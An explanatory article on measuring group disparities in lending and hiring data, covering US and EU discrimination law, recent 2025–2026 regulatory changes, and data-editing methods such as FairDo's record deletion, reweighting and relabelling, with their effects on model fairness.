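In one of two replies published in 2022, *Algorithmic Fairness and Base Rate Tracking*, Benjamin Eva accepts that the coin example defeats the usual criteria. He proposes instead that differences between groups' average risk scores should match the differences in how often the predicted event happens. Under this criterion, a lender's average risk scores for A and C could differ only as much as their repayment rates do.

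In *People are not coins*, Eleonora Viganò, Corinna Hertweck, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi object to the coin example itself. The label on a coin is information about that coin alone, whereas most predictions about people use data on other people who resemble them. Viganò and her colleagues argue that this difference matters morally, so a criterion that is unnecessary for coins may still be necessary for people. A credit score, for example, estimates an applicant's chance of repaying from the records of earlier borrowers, so an applicant from C who would have repaid can be refused a loan because other people defaulted.

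## How laws and regulators compare group rates

American and European law both allow a discrimination claim to start from a difference between group rates, which the defendant can then try to justify. American regulators use the ratio of the rates, American courts often measure the difference in standard deviations, and European judges have no fixed figure to apply. Neither legal system has adopted the absolute difference as its official measure.

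### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

US employment law calls this kind of claim disparate impact. It dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case about a company that required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. The requirements excluded more black than white workers, and neither was closely related to doing the jobs well. The Supreme Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans job discrimination, forbids such practices even if the employer means no harm. Congress added the theory to the statute in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, describes the three steps of a case:

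1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

Group rates matter mainly at the first step, for which the statute sets no numerical threshold. The usual threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, adopted in 1978 by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal agencies. The agencies generally treat a selection rate for any group that is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", their term for disparate impact.

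The guidelines apply to hiring, promotion and other job decisions. Lending has its own statutes, but the same arithmetic can be applied to the loan dataset.

| Group | Rate | Ratio to A's rate | Disparity with A | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1.00 | 0 | Highest rate |
| B | 40% | 0.80 | 0.10 | Just passes |
| C | 30% | 0.60 | 0.20 | Fails |

B passes because the rule applies only to ratios below four-fifths. If the lender had approved one fewer applicant from B, the ratio would have been 0.78.

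A group fails the four-fifths rule when its rate falls short of the highest rate by more than one-fifth of the highest rate. The largest disparity the rule allows is therefore 10 points when the highest rate is 50%, 18 points when it is 90%, and 2 points when it is 10%. The lowest ratio in a dataset and the maximal disparity both compare the groups with the highest and lowest rates.

Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if a recruiting campaign brought in an unusual pool of applicants, as the charity's did for group C.

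An employer that selects people in several stages has several rates to compare. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 26 of 48 black candidates and 206 of 259 white candidates passed a written test for promotion, so the black pass rate was 0.68 times the white pass rate. The state then promoted 23% of the black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that this "bottom line" was no defence against discrimination claims by the black candidates whom the test had eliminated.

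### Two or three standard deviations

The best-known statistical test in American discrimination law comes from *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about grand jury selection. Mexican Americans made up 79.1% of the population of a Texas county but only 339 of the 870 people summoned over eleven years. Random selection would have produced about 688 on average. The standard deviation of that count is √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209), or about 12, so the shortfall was about 29 standard deviations. The Court said in a footnote that, for large samples, a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random.

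A threshold of three standard deviations is much stricter than a threshold of two. Chance alone produces a gap of more than two standard deviations in about one in 22 samples, and a gap of more than three in about one in 370.

In the loan dataset, the size of the gap depends on the calculation used. A quarter of the applicants belong to C, so C's expected share of the 170 approvals is 42.5, but C received 30. Under the Court's formula, the standard deviation is 5.6 and the shortfall is 2.2 standard deviations. That formula suits a small draw from a large population, but this lender approved 170 of only 400 applicants. Correcting for this lowers the standard deviation to 4.3 and raises the shortfall to 2.9 standard deviations. Comparing C directly with A gives a gap of 3.5 standard deviations.

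The choice of benchmark can matter more than the formula. *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, decided later in 1977, concerned a district near St. Louis where 15 of 405 newly hired teachers were black. Black teachers made up 15.4% of the relevant labour market if it included the city, and the shortfall in hiring was then more than six standard deviations. If it excluded the city, they made up 5.7%, and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the trial court to determine which area to use.

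Statistical significance and the four-fifths rule can disagree because the ratio does not depend on the number of people in each group. If two groups of 50 applicants each have a true approval rate of 30%, their sample rates will fail the four-fifths rule nearly half the time. The agencies gave an example of this problem in the questions and answers they published with the guidelines. An employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 black applicants, so the ratio is 0.75. If the employer had hired one more black applicant in place of a white one, the black hiring rate would have been higher, so the agencies would not assume adverse impact without other evidence.

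With large groups, a difference in rates can pass the ratio test and still be statistically significant. If an employer hired 50% of 10,000 men and 42% of 10,000 women, the ratio would be 0.84, which passes, but the gap would be more than eleven standard errors.

In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), the four-fifths rule and a test of statistical significance gave different results. Over eight years, about 1.3% of black police officers and cadets and just under 0.3% of white ones tested positive for cocaine in a hair test. The ratio of the black pass rate to the white pass rate was about 0.99, so the hair test satisfied the four-fifths rule. The federal appeals court held that the statistically significant difference was enough for the first step of a disparate impact case, and declined to require practical significance as well. The hair test would have failed the four-fifths rule if the rule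 were applied to failure rates, because the ratio of the white rate to the black rate was about 0.23.

### Federal policy since April 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on 23 April 2025. The order sets a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*. The order tells agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws to the extent that they include such liability, and tells the Attorney General to consider whether federal authority overrides state laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) justifies the order by arguing that disparate-impact liability forces employers and others to rebalance outcomes along racial lines.

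*Trump Executive Order Takes Aim at Disparate-Impact Liability* (Gaston, 2025) quotes the order's claim that disparate-impact theory creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever there are "any differences in outcomes". That would be a test of exact parity, which almost every employer would fail. The four-fifths rule instead allows a group's selection rate to be up to a fifth lower than the highest group's, and a plaintiff also has to identify the practice that caused the gap.

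An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so most changes since then have been to regulations and enforcement. In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded the disparate-impact parts of its rules under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal funds. On 9 June 2026 its Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. The office interprets Title VII to mean that tests and background checks are presumptively job-related, that an employer needs only a rational business purpose, and that disparate impact is a way of detecting probable intent. Statistics could still serve as evidence of intentional discrimination.

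The Office of Legal Counsel argues that fear of liability pushes employers to make decisions by race, and its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven discarded the results of firefighter promotion exams because white candidates had done better. On the captain's exam, 16 of 25 white candidates and 3 of 8 black candidates passed, so the black pass rate was 0.59 times the white rate. The Supreme Court ruled against the city, holding that a significant statistical disparity alone was far from a strong basis for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case. The case shows that the incentive is real, but the ruling also limits how far an employer may lawfully act on it. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, takes the opposing view in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows defends disparate impact as one of the few existing checks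 on software that screens job applicants, because it requires a screening device to measure what the job needs.

Other agencies acted on the opinion within weeks. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for federal hiring, removed references to the guidelines from its regulations, effective 31 July. NT Lakis expects the change to have limited practical effect on private employers (*OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*). In October the EEOC voted to withdraw its guidance on arrest and conviction records, which covered employers that screen applicants with a criminal history (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

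The EEOC has also stopped collecting data that helped it find disparities. In July it proposed to end the yearly reports in which large employers list their workers by race, sex and job category, and on 8 December it voted 2–1 to do so, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Investigators used the reports to decide where to look, but the reports could not show whether an employer met the four-fifths rule because they gave the make-up of its workforce, not the rate at which it hired applicants.

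The 1978 guidelines were still in effect in June 2026. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November rescinding their interpretive parts, to take effect in January 2027. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the commission voted 2–1 for the rescission on 8 December. NPR's account of the commission's votes that week does not mention this one, so TrustList's report needs confirmation from an official text. On the planned timetable, the four-fifths rule would remain in the EEOC's guidelines until January.

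Rescinding the guidelines would have a limited effect. The EEOC acknowledges that it can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting, and courts have long treated the four-fifths threshold as a rule of thumb. The National Law Review notes that Title VII's three-step test would survive, that private plaintiffs and state agencies could still use it, and that the EEOC's action would not bind the other agencies that apply the guidelines. Employers would lose an official method of defending a test, though judges might continue to use that method.

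### New York City's hiring-tool audits

New York City uses the same ratio but sets no minimum value for it. Its Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

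The auditor divides each category's selection rate by the rate of the most selected category. The city requires these "impact ratios" by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the loan dataset came from a hiring tool, the ratios would be 1.00 for both sexes, 0.80 for B and 0.60 for C. Among the six combinations, women in C would have the lowest ratio, 0.40.

Many tools produce a score instead of a decision. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each category that scored above the median for the whole sample. Few employers hire half of their applicants, so this share can differ greatly from the share that employers select. In the earlier example of scores for A and C, the ratio would be about 0.64 at the median, but 0.33 for an employer that accepted only scores of 80 or more.

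An auditor may leave a category with less than 2% of the data out of the ratios, but must justify the omission and still report the category's size and rate. The five refused applicants from group D would be 1.2% of 405 people, so the auditor could omit their ratio of zero. The law penalises employers for failing to audit, publish the results or notify applicants, but a low ratio does not by itself break the law.

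### "Particular disadvantage" in European law

The European directive on racial equality, unlike the American guidelines, covers goods and services available to the public, including loans. It defines indirect discrimination to include a neutral rule that "would put" people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, so a claimant does not have to wait for a completed dataset. Such a rule is lawful if it has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means. The directive's preamble says national rules may allow any kind of proof, including statistics.

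Earlier European law came closer to a numerical test. *Seymour-Smith* (1999) concerned a British rule that workers could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition. The disparity was 0.085 and the ratio 0.89, though the ratio between the rates of not qualifying was only 0.73. The European Court of Justice asked whether a "considerably smaller percentage" of women than men qualified, and thought these figures did not appear to show that. It added that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted over a long period, and left national judges to decide whether the figures covered enough people or merely reflected chance. Britain's House of Lords later found by a majority that the persistent gap did show a disparate effect, but accepted the government's justification.

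The newer phrase, "particular disadvantage", sets no percentage threshold. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district and about 1.7 metres up elsewhere. The Court held that a disadvantage need not be serious or obvious, as long as it falls particularly on people of one origin. Under this test, C's 20-point gap would probably be enough to make the lender justify its criteria, and B's 10-point gap might be too. No rule like four-fifths would give the lender a safe margin.

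### Training data under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) regulates the data used to build a model as well as the model's decisions. It classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as "high-risk", so it would cover a model trained on the loan dataset. Article 10 requires developers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be sufficiently representative and have "appropriate statistical properties" for the people on whom the system will be used.

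Recital 67, part of the Act's preamble, warns that historical data can carry bias and that a system's outputs can reinforce this bias when they are later used as inputs. Neither text names a measure or a limit. A representative dataset can also lack parity. If a quarter of the lender's future applicants will come from C, the 400 records represent the groups in the right proportions, but the disparity is still 0.20.

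Developers need data on people's race to measure a racial disparity, and European data protection law treats such data as sensitive. It does not treat sex or age as sensitive, so developers can measure disparities by sex or age more easily. The EU AI Act permits developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. They must restrict access to the sensitive data, must not share them, and must delete them once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving this permission to a separate article and extending it to other AI systems.

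That proposal led to an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

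Late technical standards were a main reason for the delay. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing one standard on the quality of datasets and another on managing bias, and both were still drafts when the Commission proposed the delay. An existing international report, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), describes demographic parity alongside several other measures without prescribing any of them.

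### What the law leaves open

These rules leave most decisions about how to measure disparity to the analyst. Title VII and the European directives do not specify whether to use a difference, a ratio or an odds ratio, and the AI Act does not specify whether to compare rates at all.

The American guidelines and the New York rules compare each group with the one that has the highest rate in the sample, which may be highest only by chance. With ten groups of 50 people and a true rate of 30% in each, the expected gap between the highest and lowest sample rates is 20 points, so an employer who treats all groups equally will usually fail the four-fifths rule. European law compares people with "other persons", which could mean the best-treated group or everyone else. For C, the gap is 0.20 in the first case and 0.17 in the second.

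None of these rules combines the gaps into one figure for a dataset, so the summed disparity has no legal counterpart. It can also disagree with the four-fifths rule, which is applied to each group separately. If six groups have rates of 50% and six have rates of 41%, the summed disparity is 3.24, but every ratio is at least 0.82 and all twelve groups pass. If two groups have rates of 10% and 7%, the sum is only 0.03, but the lower group fails with a ratio of 0.7.

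Courts and regulators give the least guidance on sample size. The Supreme Court's footnote refers to "large samples" without giving a number, and New York's 2% threshold depends on a group's share of the data, not its size. An auditor may leave out a group of 1,900 in a dataset of 100,000 people, even though its rate would be precise to within about two percentage points. But the auditor must include a group of eight in a dataset of 400, where one decision changes the group's rate by 12.5 points.

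## Lowering the measured disparity by deleting records

A lender can make its records show parity before it trains a model on them by deleting some. In the loan dataset, it could delete the records of 40 of C's 70 refused applicants and 20 of B's 60. C would then have 30 approvals among 60 applicants, and B would have 40 among 80. All three groups would have an approval rate of 50%, and every disparity would be zero. The lender would lose 60 records, 15% of the dataset, without changing any past decision.

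Another plan deletes the records of 34 approved applicants and one refused applicant from A, and of 25 refused applicants from C. A then has 66 approvals among 165 applicants and C has 30 among 75, so every group's approval rate is 40%. Like the first plan, this one removes 60 records and brings the disparity to zero. The first plan makes the lender look more generous to B and C than it was, while this one makes it look more generous to C and less generous to A.

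Since both plans select records by outcome, an auditor needs the complete file. Duong and Conrad instead propose deleting records in the hope of keeping a model from learning the gap. They delete only from the training data and test the model on data they have left intact.

### How FairDo chooses the records

The FairDo package gives each record a switch bᵢ, which is 1 if the record stays and 0 if it goes. It then looks for the setting of the switches that minimises

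ψ({dᵢ : bᵢ = 1}),

where dᵢ is the i-th record and ψ is whichever measure of disparity the user has chosen. With 400 records there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible subsets, a number with 121 digits, so no program can try them all.

The package treats the measure as a black box. It passes a subset to the measure, gets a number back and uses no other information about how the measure works. A user can therefore replace the maximal disparity with the summed disparity or the subgroup measure without touching the search. The price is that finding the best subset becomes NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast method that always succeeds. Duong and Conrad use a genetic algorithm, which improves a collection of candidate solutions by imitating natural selection:

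1. Create 100 random subsets of the records.
2. Score each subset and choose the ones with the lowest disparity as parents.
3. Combine the parents in pairs. Each switch in a new subset comes from one parent or the other with equal probability.
4. Flip 5% of the switches in each new subset at random.
5. Repeat for up to 500 generations, and stop early if 50 generations pass without an improvement.

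Over 15 runs, deleting records this way lowered the average maximal disparity from 0.17 to 0.05 in Adult, from 0.25 to 0.07 in Bank and from 0.27 to 0.01 in COMPAS. Most runs took less than five minutes.

A black-box search is more general than necessary for statistical disparity with a single protected attribute. The measure depends only on how many people in each group have each outcome, so simple arithmetic was enough to find both plans for the loan dataset. The search cannot use this fact, and it is more useful for measures that have no such shortcut.

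### Missing groups and lost records

Duong and Conrad show with four records how a search for the lowest disparity can go wrong.

| Record | Group | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |

Groups 0 and 1 each have a rate of 100% and group 2 has a rate of 50%, so the maximal disparity is 0.50. Deleting record 3 raises group 2's rate to 100% and lowers the disparity to 0. Deleting records 3 and 4 also lowers it to 0, but by removing group 2 entirely, which leaves only the two groups with equal rates. Duong and Conrad liken removing a group this way to underreporting discrimination.

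This problem is common among the subsets of these four records. If a subset with only one group counts as having no disparity, nine of the 15 non-empty subsets score 0, and only one of those nine contains all three groups.

Their first remedy is a coverage rule, which requires every group to keep at least one record. They enforce it by changing the score:

ψ̂ = max(ψ, 1 + ε) if any group is missing, and ψ̂ = ψ otherwise.

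Here ψ is the maximal disparity, which cannot exceed 1, and ε is a small positive number (0.01 in the experiments). A subset that is missing a group therefore scores 1.01, worse than any subset that includes every group. The summed disparity can be much larger than 1, so it would need a larger penalty.

Coverage alone is a weak requirement, because the lender could keep one approved applicant from each group, delete the other 397 records and get a disparity of 0. The second remedy is therefore to minimise data loss, the share of records deleted, as well as disparity. In the loan dataset, keeping every record gives a disparity of 0.20 and no loss. Deleting 25 refused applicants from C gives a disparity of 0.10 and a loss of 6.25%, and the plan that deletes 60 records gives 0 and 15%. Each reduction in disparity loses more data, so the user has to choose between these options.

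FairDo can show the user a range of such options or combine the goals in one score, which divides the disparity by a scaling number and adds the data loss. Duong and Conrad tried two scaling numbers, 1.01 (the penalised maximum) and the original dataset's disparity. In Adult, each point of disparity counts about six times as much with the second as with the first.

| Dataset | Original disparity | Scaled by 1.01 | Scaled by the original disparity |
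|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 17% | 16%, with 99% of records kept | 5%, with 54% kept |
| Bank | 25% | 25%, with 99% kept | 6%, with 51% kept |
| COMPAS | 21% | 15%, with 94% kept | 1%, with 54% kept |

The program left the Adult and Bank data almost unchanged with the first setting, but deleted nearly half of each dataset with the second. Some of that loss probably comes from the search method, which starts with randomly chosen subsets that each keep between 50% and 99% of the records. Narrowing a gap with the fewest deletions means removing people with one particular outcome from one particular group.

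### Experiments with several protected attributes

In the experiments for their 2024 paper on multiple protected attributes, Duong and Conrad used FairDo to minimise either the separate-attribute measure or the subgroup measure, without the coverage penalty. They set aside 20% of each dataset for testing, deleted records only from the other 80%, and averaged the results of ten trials.

| Dataset | Separate attributes | Subgroups | Subgroups remaining |
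|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 20% to 13% | 31% to 16% | 10 of 10 |
| Bank | 24% to 5% | 33% to 15% | 46.2 of 48 |
| COMPAS | 30% to 5% | 100% to 17% | 28.8 of 34 |

The paper gives the average reduction as 28%, but this is the average of the six falls in percentage points. The average relative fall is about 64%. The 83-point fall for the COMPAS subgroups is half of the total, and the other five falls average 17 points.

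That 83-point fall is also the least trustworthy result, since the program deleted an average of 5.2 of the 34 subgroups entirely. Duong and Conrad write that removing subgroups seems inevitable here. They are right, because deleting some members of a subgroup in which everyone has the same outcome cannot change its rate. The disparity stays at 100% as long as one subgroup with a rate of 0% and one with a rate of 100% each keep at least one record, so the program could lower it only by deleting every subgroup at one extreme. With the coverage penalty, no reduction would have been possible.

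Duong and Conrad then trained logistic regression, support vector machine, random forest and neural network models on both the original and the trimmed data. On the unmodified test data, the models trained on trimmed data made decisions with clearly smaller disparities, and their performance fell by only 1% to 3%. For the Bank data, the random forest's subgroup disparity fell from 38% to 15%.

In their other 2024 paper, on coverage and data loss, Duong and Conrad used the same three datasets and four kinds of model, but only one protected attribute at a time. They saw no clear trend in the models' fairness, and in one experiment the decisions were significantly less fair after the deletion. They conclude that deletion guarantees an improvement only in the training data. Some settings deleted almost nothing, which explains part of the difference between the two papers, but others brought the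 training disparity down to between 1% and 11%. Chance may also have affected the more favourable paper's results, because the COMPAS test data have about 1,440 people, or some 42 per subgroup, so the highest and lowest subgroup rates are noisy.

### Relabelling, reweighting and adding records

Deletion is one of several ways to bring a dataset to parity. In the loan dataset, the main alternatives look like this.

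| Method | Change | Records | Rates of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Remove 20 refused from B and 40 from C | 340 | 50%, 50%, 50% |
| Relabelling | Turn 15 of A's approvals into refusals, and 3 of B's and 12 of C's refusals into approvals | 400 | 42.5%, 43%, 42% |
| Reweighting | Give each record a weight between 0.82 and 1.42 | 400 | 42.5%, 42.5%, 42.5% |
| Adding records | Add 35 refused from A, 4 approved from B and 21 approved from C | 460 | 42.6%, 42.3%, 42.1% |

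Relabelling, also called "massaging", is the method Žliobaitė applied to the Adult dataset. According to *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), which uses it as a baseline, the analyst fits a model to the data, ranks people with it, and uses the ranking to choose whose labels to change. The method changes few records, but the new labels are false, so the data would show twelve people in C as having loans that the lender refused them.

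Reweighting changes neither the records nor the labels. It tells the training algorithm to count some records more than others. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, use the formula that Kamiran and Calders introduced:

w = P(Z = i) × P(Y = y) / P(Z = i, Y = y).

Reweighting gives each record with group i and outcome y a weight equal to the share of records that would have that group and outcome under parity, divided by the actual share. Group C would have 42.5 approvals under parity but has 30, so each of its approved applicants gets a weight of 42.5/30 = 1.42, and each of its refused applicants gets 57.5/70 = 0.82. Deletion can be seen as a crude form of reweighting in which every weight is 0 or 1.

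Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, ran four methods on Adult, COMPAS and a German credit dataset. Reweighting brought the signed difference to 0 in all three (from −0.195 in Adult) without changing the number of favourable outcomes. Learned Fair Representations, which replaces the records with a new encoding that hides group membership, also scored well on parity, but only by levelling outcomes down or up. It cut the favourable outcomes in COMPAS from 2,795 to 161 of 5,278 people, and gave all 1,000 people in the German data a good credit rating. A third method, which edits people's features but not their outcomes, left the signed differences unchanged, because the measure ignores features and so cannot show whether the method works.

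An analyst can also generate synthetic records. FairDo does this with a Gaussian copula, a statistical model fitted to the original data. When Duong and Conrad let the program delete records from the merged real and synthetic data, the maximal disparity in the Adult dataset fell from 0.23 to 0.04. When the program had to keep every real record and could only choose which synthetic ones to add, the disparity fell only to 0.16, slightly below the 0.17 of the real data alone.

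Synthetic records help when a dataset is too small for records to be deleted, or when privacy rules forbid the use of real ones. But it is hard to check whether a synthetic applicant has the right outcome, and Duong and Conrad warn that models trained on such data may make more errors about real people. According to *FairDiffuseVQVAE* (2026), which presents another generator of synthetic tables, a model trained on debiased synthetic data may look fair while operating in a biased world.

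*A Principled Approach for Data Bias Mitigation* (Scarone, Viola and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding real records from other sources instead of deleting existing ones. In the paper's version of the Adult dataset, 1,179 of 10,771 women and 6,662 of 21,790 men have a high income. Raising the women's rate to match the men's takes about 3,045 more high-income women. In the paper's hypothetical case, the analysts can find only 3,000 such women, but they also find 4,500 men with lower incomes. Adding all of those men lowers the men's rate to 25%, and 2,077 more high-income women are then enough to match it.

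Their general method also keeps the overall share of each outcome unchanged, as in the last row of the table above. On a version of COMPAS with 60,798 risk scores, it requires adding 11,621 records, including 7,934 non-white men with a low score. Finding them could be difficult. Although every added record would be true, the analyst would be choosing people by their group and outcome, so the resulting rates would not describe any actual population. Scarone and colleagues tested models on accuracy, precision and recall, and found little loss and some gains. They did not report whether the models' decisions were closer to parity.

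### Effects on a model's decisions

Whether any of this helps applicants depends on what a model does after training. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction*, proved a simple relation for the records that the model trained on:

gap in the model's decisions = gap in the data + error bias.

The error bias for A and C is (false approvals − false refusals) in A minus the same quantity in C, with each count taken as a share of its group. Suppose the lender has trimmed its data so that A and C both have a rate of 50%. A model wrongly approves 10% of A and wrongly refuses another 10%, so it approves 50%. In C it wrongly approves 5% and wrongly refuses 15%, so it approves 40%. The model is right about 80% of the people in each group, but it reintroduces a disparity of 10 points. A model is sure to reproduce the parity of its training data only if it makes no errors.

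A further problem is that deleting records changes the training data but not the pool of new applicants. The lender in the earlier example approved 60% of applicants with a strong credit history and 20% of the rest. Three quarters of A's applicants and one quarter of C's had a strong history, so the gap in the training data is 0.20. A model that uses only credit history and predicts the more likely outcome would approve everyone with a strong history and nobody else. It would approve 75% of A and 25% of C, a gap of 0.50.

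Deleting 40 of C's refused applicants would not help, because the model would make the same decisions. Whichever 40 the lender deletes, at least 60% of the remaining people with a strong history were approved, and at most 29% of those with a weak one. Reweighting would fail too, since the weighted approval rates would be 57% for a strong history and 24% for a weak one.

Zhang and colleagues found a milder version of this. They built a simulated population from Adult with a true gap of 0.13 between men and women, drew 100 training sets of each size, and relabelled them until the gap was 0.004 or less. Decision trees trained on these data still had a gap of between 0.06 and 0.07 in the population. Randomly flipping some of the trees' predictions to offset the error bias reduced the gap to about 0.015. A method that edits features also brought the training gap close to zero, but the population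 gap was about 0.10 even after the same correction. Their proof explains this difference by showing that a guarantee for new people is possible if the analyst changes only the labels, because new people then resemble the training data in every other respect. Deletion changes the mix of people in the data, so by the same reasoning it should carry no such guarantee.

Disparities in data and in model decisions tend to move together when nobody is trying to manipulate them. *Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing* (Shome, Cruz and van Deursen, 2024) trained four kinds of model 50 times on each of eight combinations of dataset and protected attribute. With smaller random samples, whose disparities varied more, a higher disparity in the data usually came with a higher one in the models' decisions. The relation mostly disappeared with larger samples, which differed little from each other.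 These results support measuring disparity in the data as an early warning. They are much weaker evidence for editing the data, because the samples varied at random, while an editor may deliberately search for the subset with the lowest measured disparity.

Direct tests of data editing give mixed results. Oldfield and colleagues found that a logistic regression model trained on reweighted Adult data stayed closer to parity at most decision thresholds, with similar accuracy. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) found that reweighting usually improved fairness, but not substantially, and did not bring the parity difference to zero. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) reported better results in simulations. Models trained on data adjusted to approximate a fairer world roughly satisfied parity and three other fairness criteria,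 where the original gaps had reached 22%. Zhang and colleagues argue, however, that changes to the features carry over to new applicants only if someone adjusts each applicant's record in the same way.

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) deliberately biased the training data of seven datasets and tested the models on unaltered data. Removing members of the disadvantaged group from the training data, in some runs all of them, did less harm than is commonly assumed. Wrongly unfavourable labels combined with features that reveal group membership could do far more harm. Deleting a whole subgroup may therefore harm a model less than Duong and Conrad feared, though the analyst can no longer measure that subgroup's rate in the training data. Deleting records also does not remove proxies such as credit history.

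Even when editing the data narrows the gap in decisions, it may harm some people. Ionescu and colleagues simulated 3,000 datasets for each of six combinations of group size and illness rate, with accurate labels throughout. Reweighting brought the groups' rates of positive predictions closer together, partly by making the model flag fewer people in the group where the illness was more common. The effect was strongest when that group made up 20% of the people and had an illness rate of 13.5%, against 10% for everyone else. In that case, the model missed about 82 more cases per 10,000 members of the group after reweighting. Roughly three quarters of the apparent improvement in the balance of missed cases came from this increase, not from better detection in the other group. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so checking it would not have revealed the extra missed cases.

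If the labels had been wrong, the same adjustment could have been an improvement. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression, which doctors may record less often among minority women because they screen fewer of these women. Reweighting would then raise predictions for a group whose illness the records understate. The disparity in the dataset would look the same whether the records were accurate or not.
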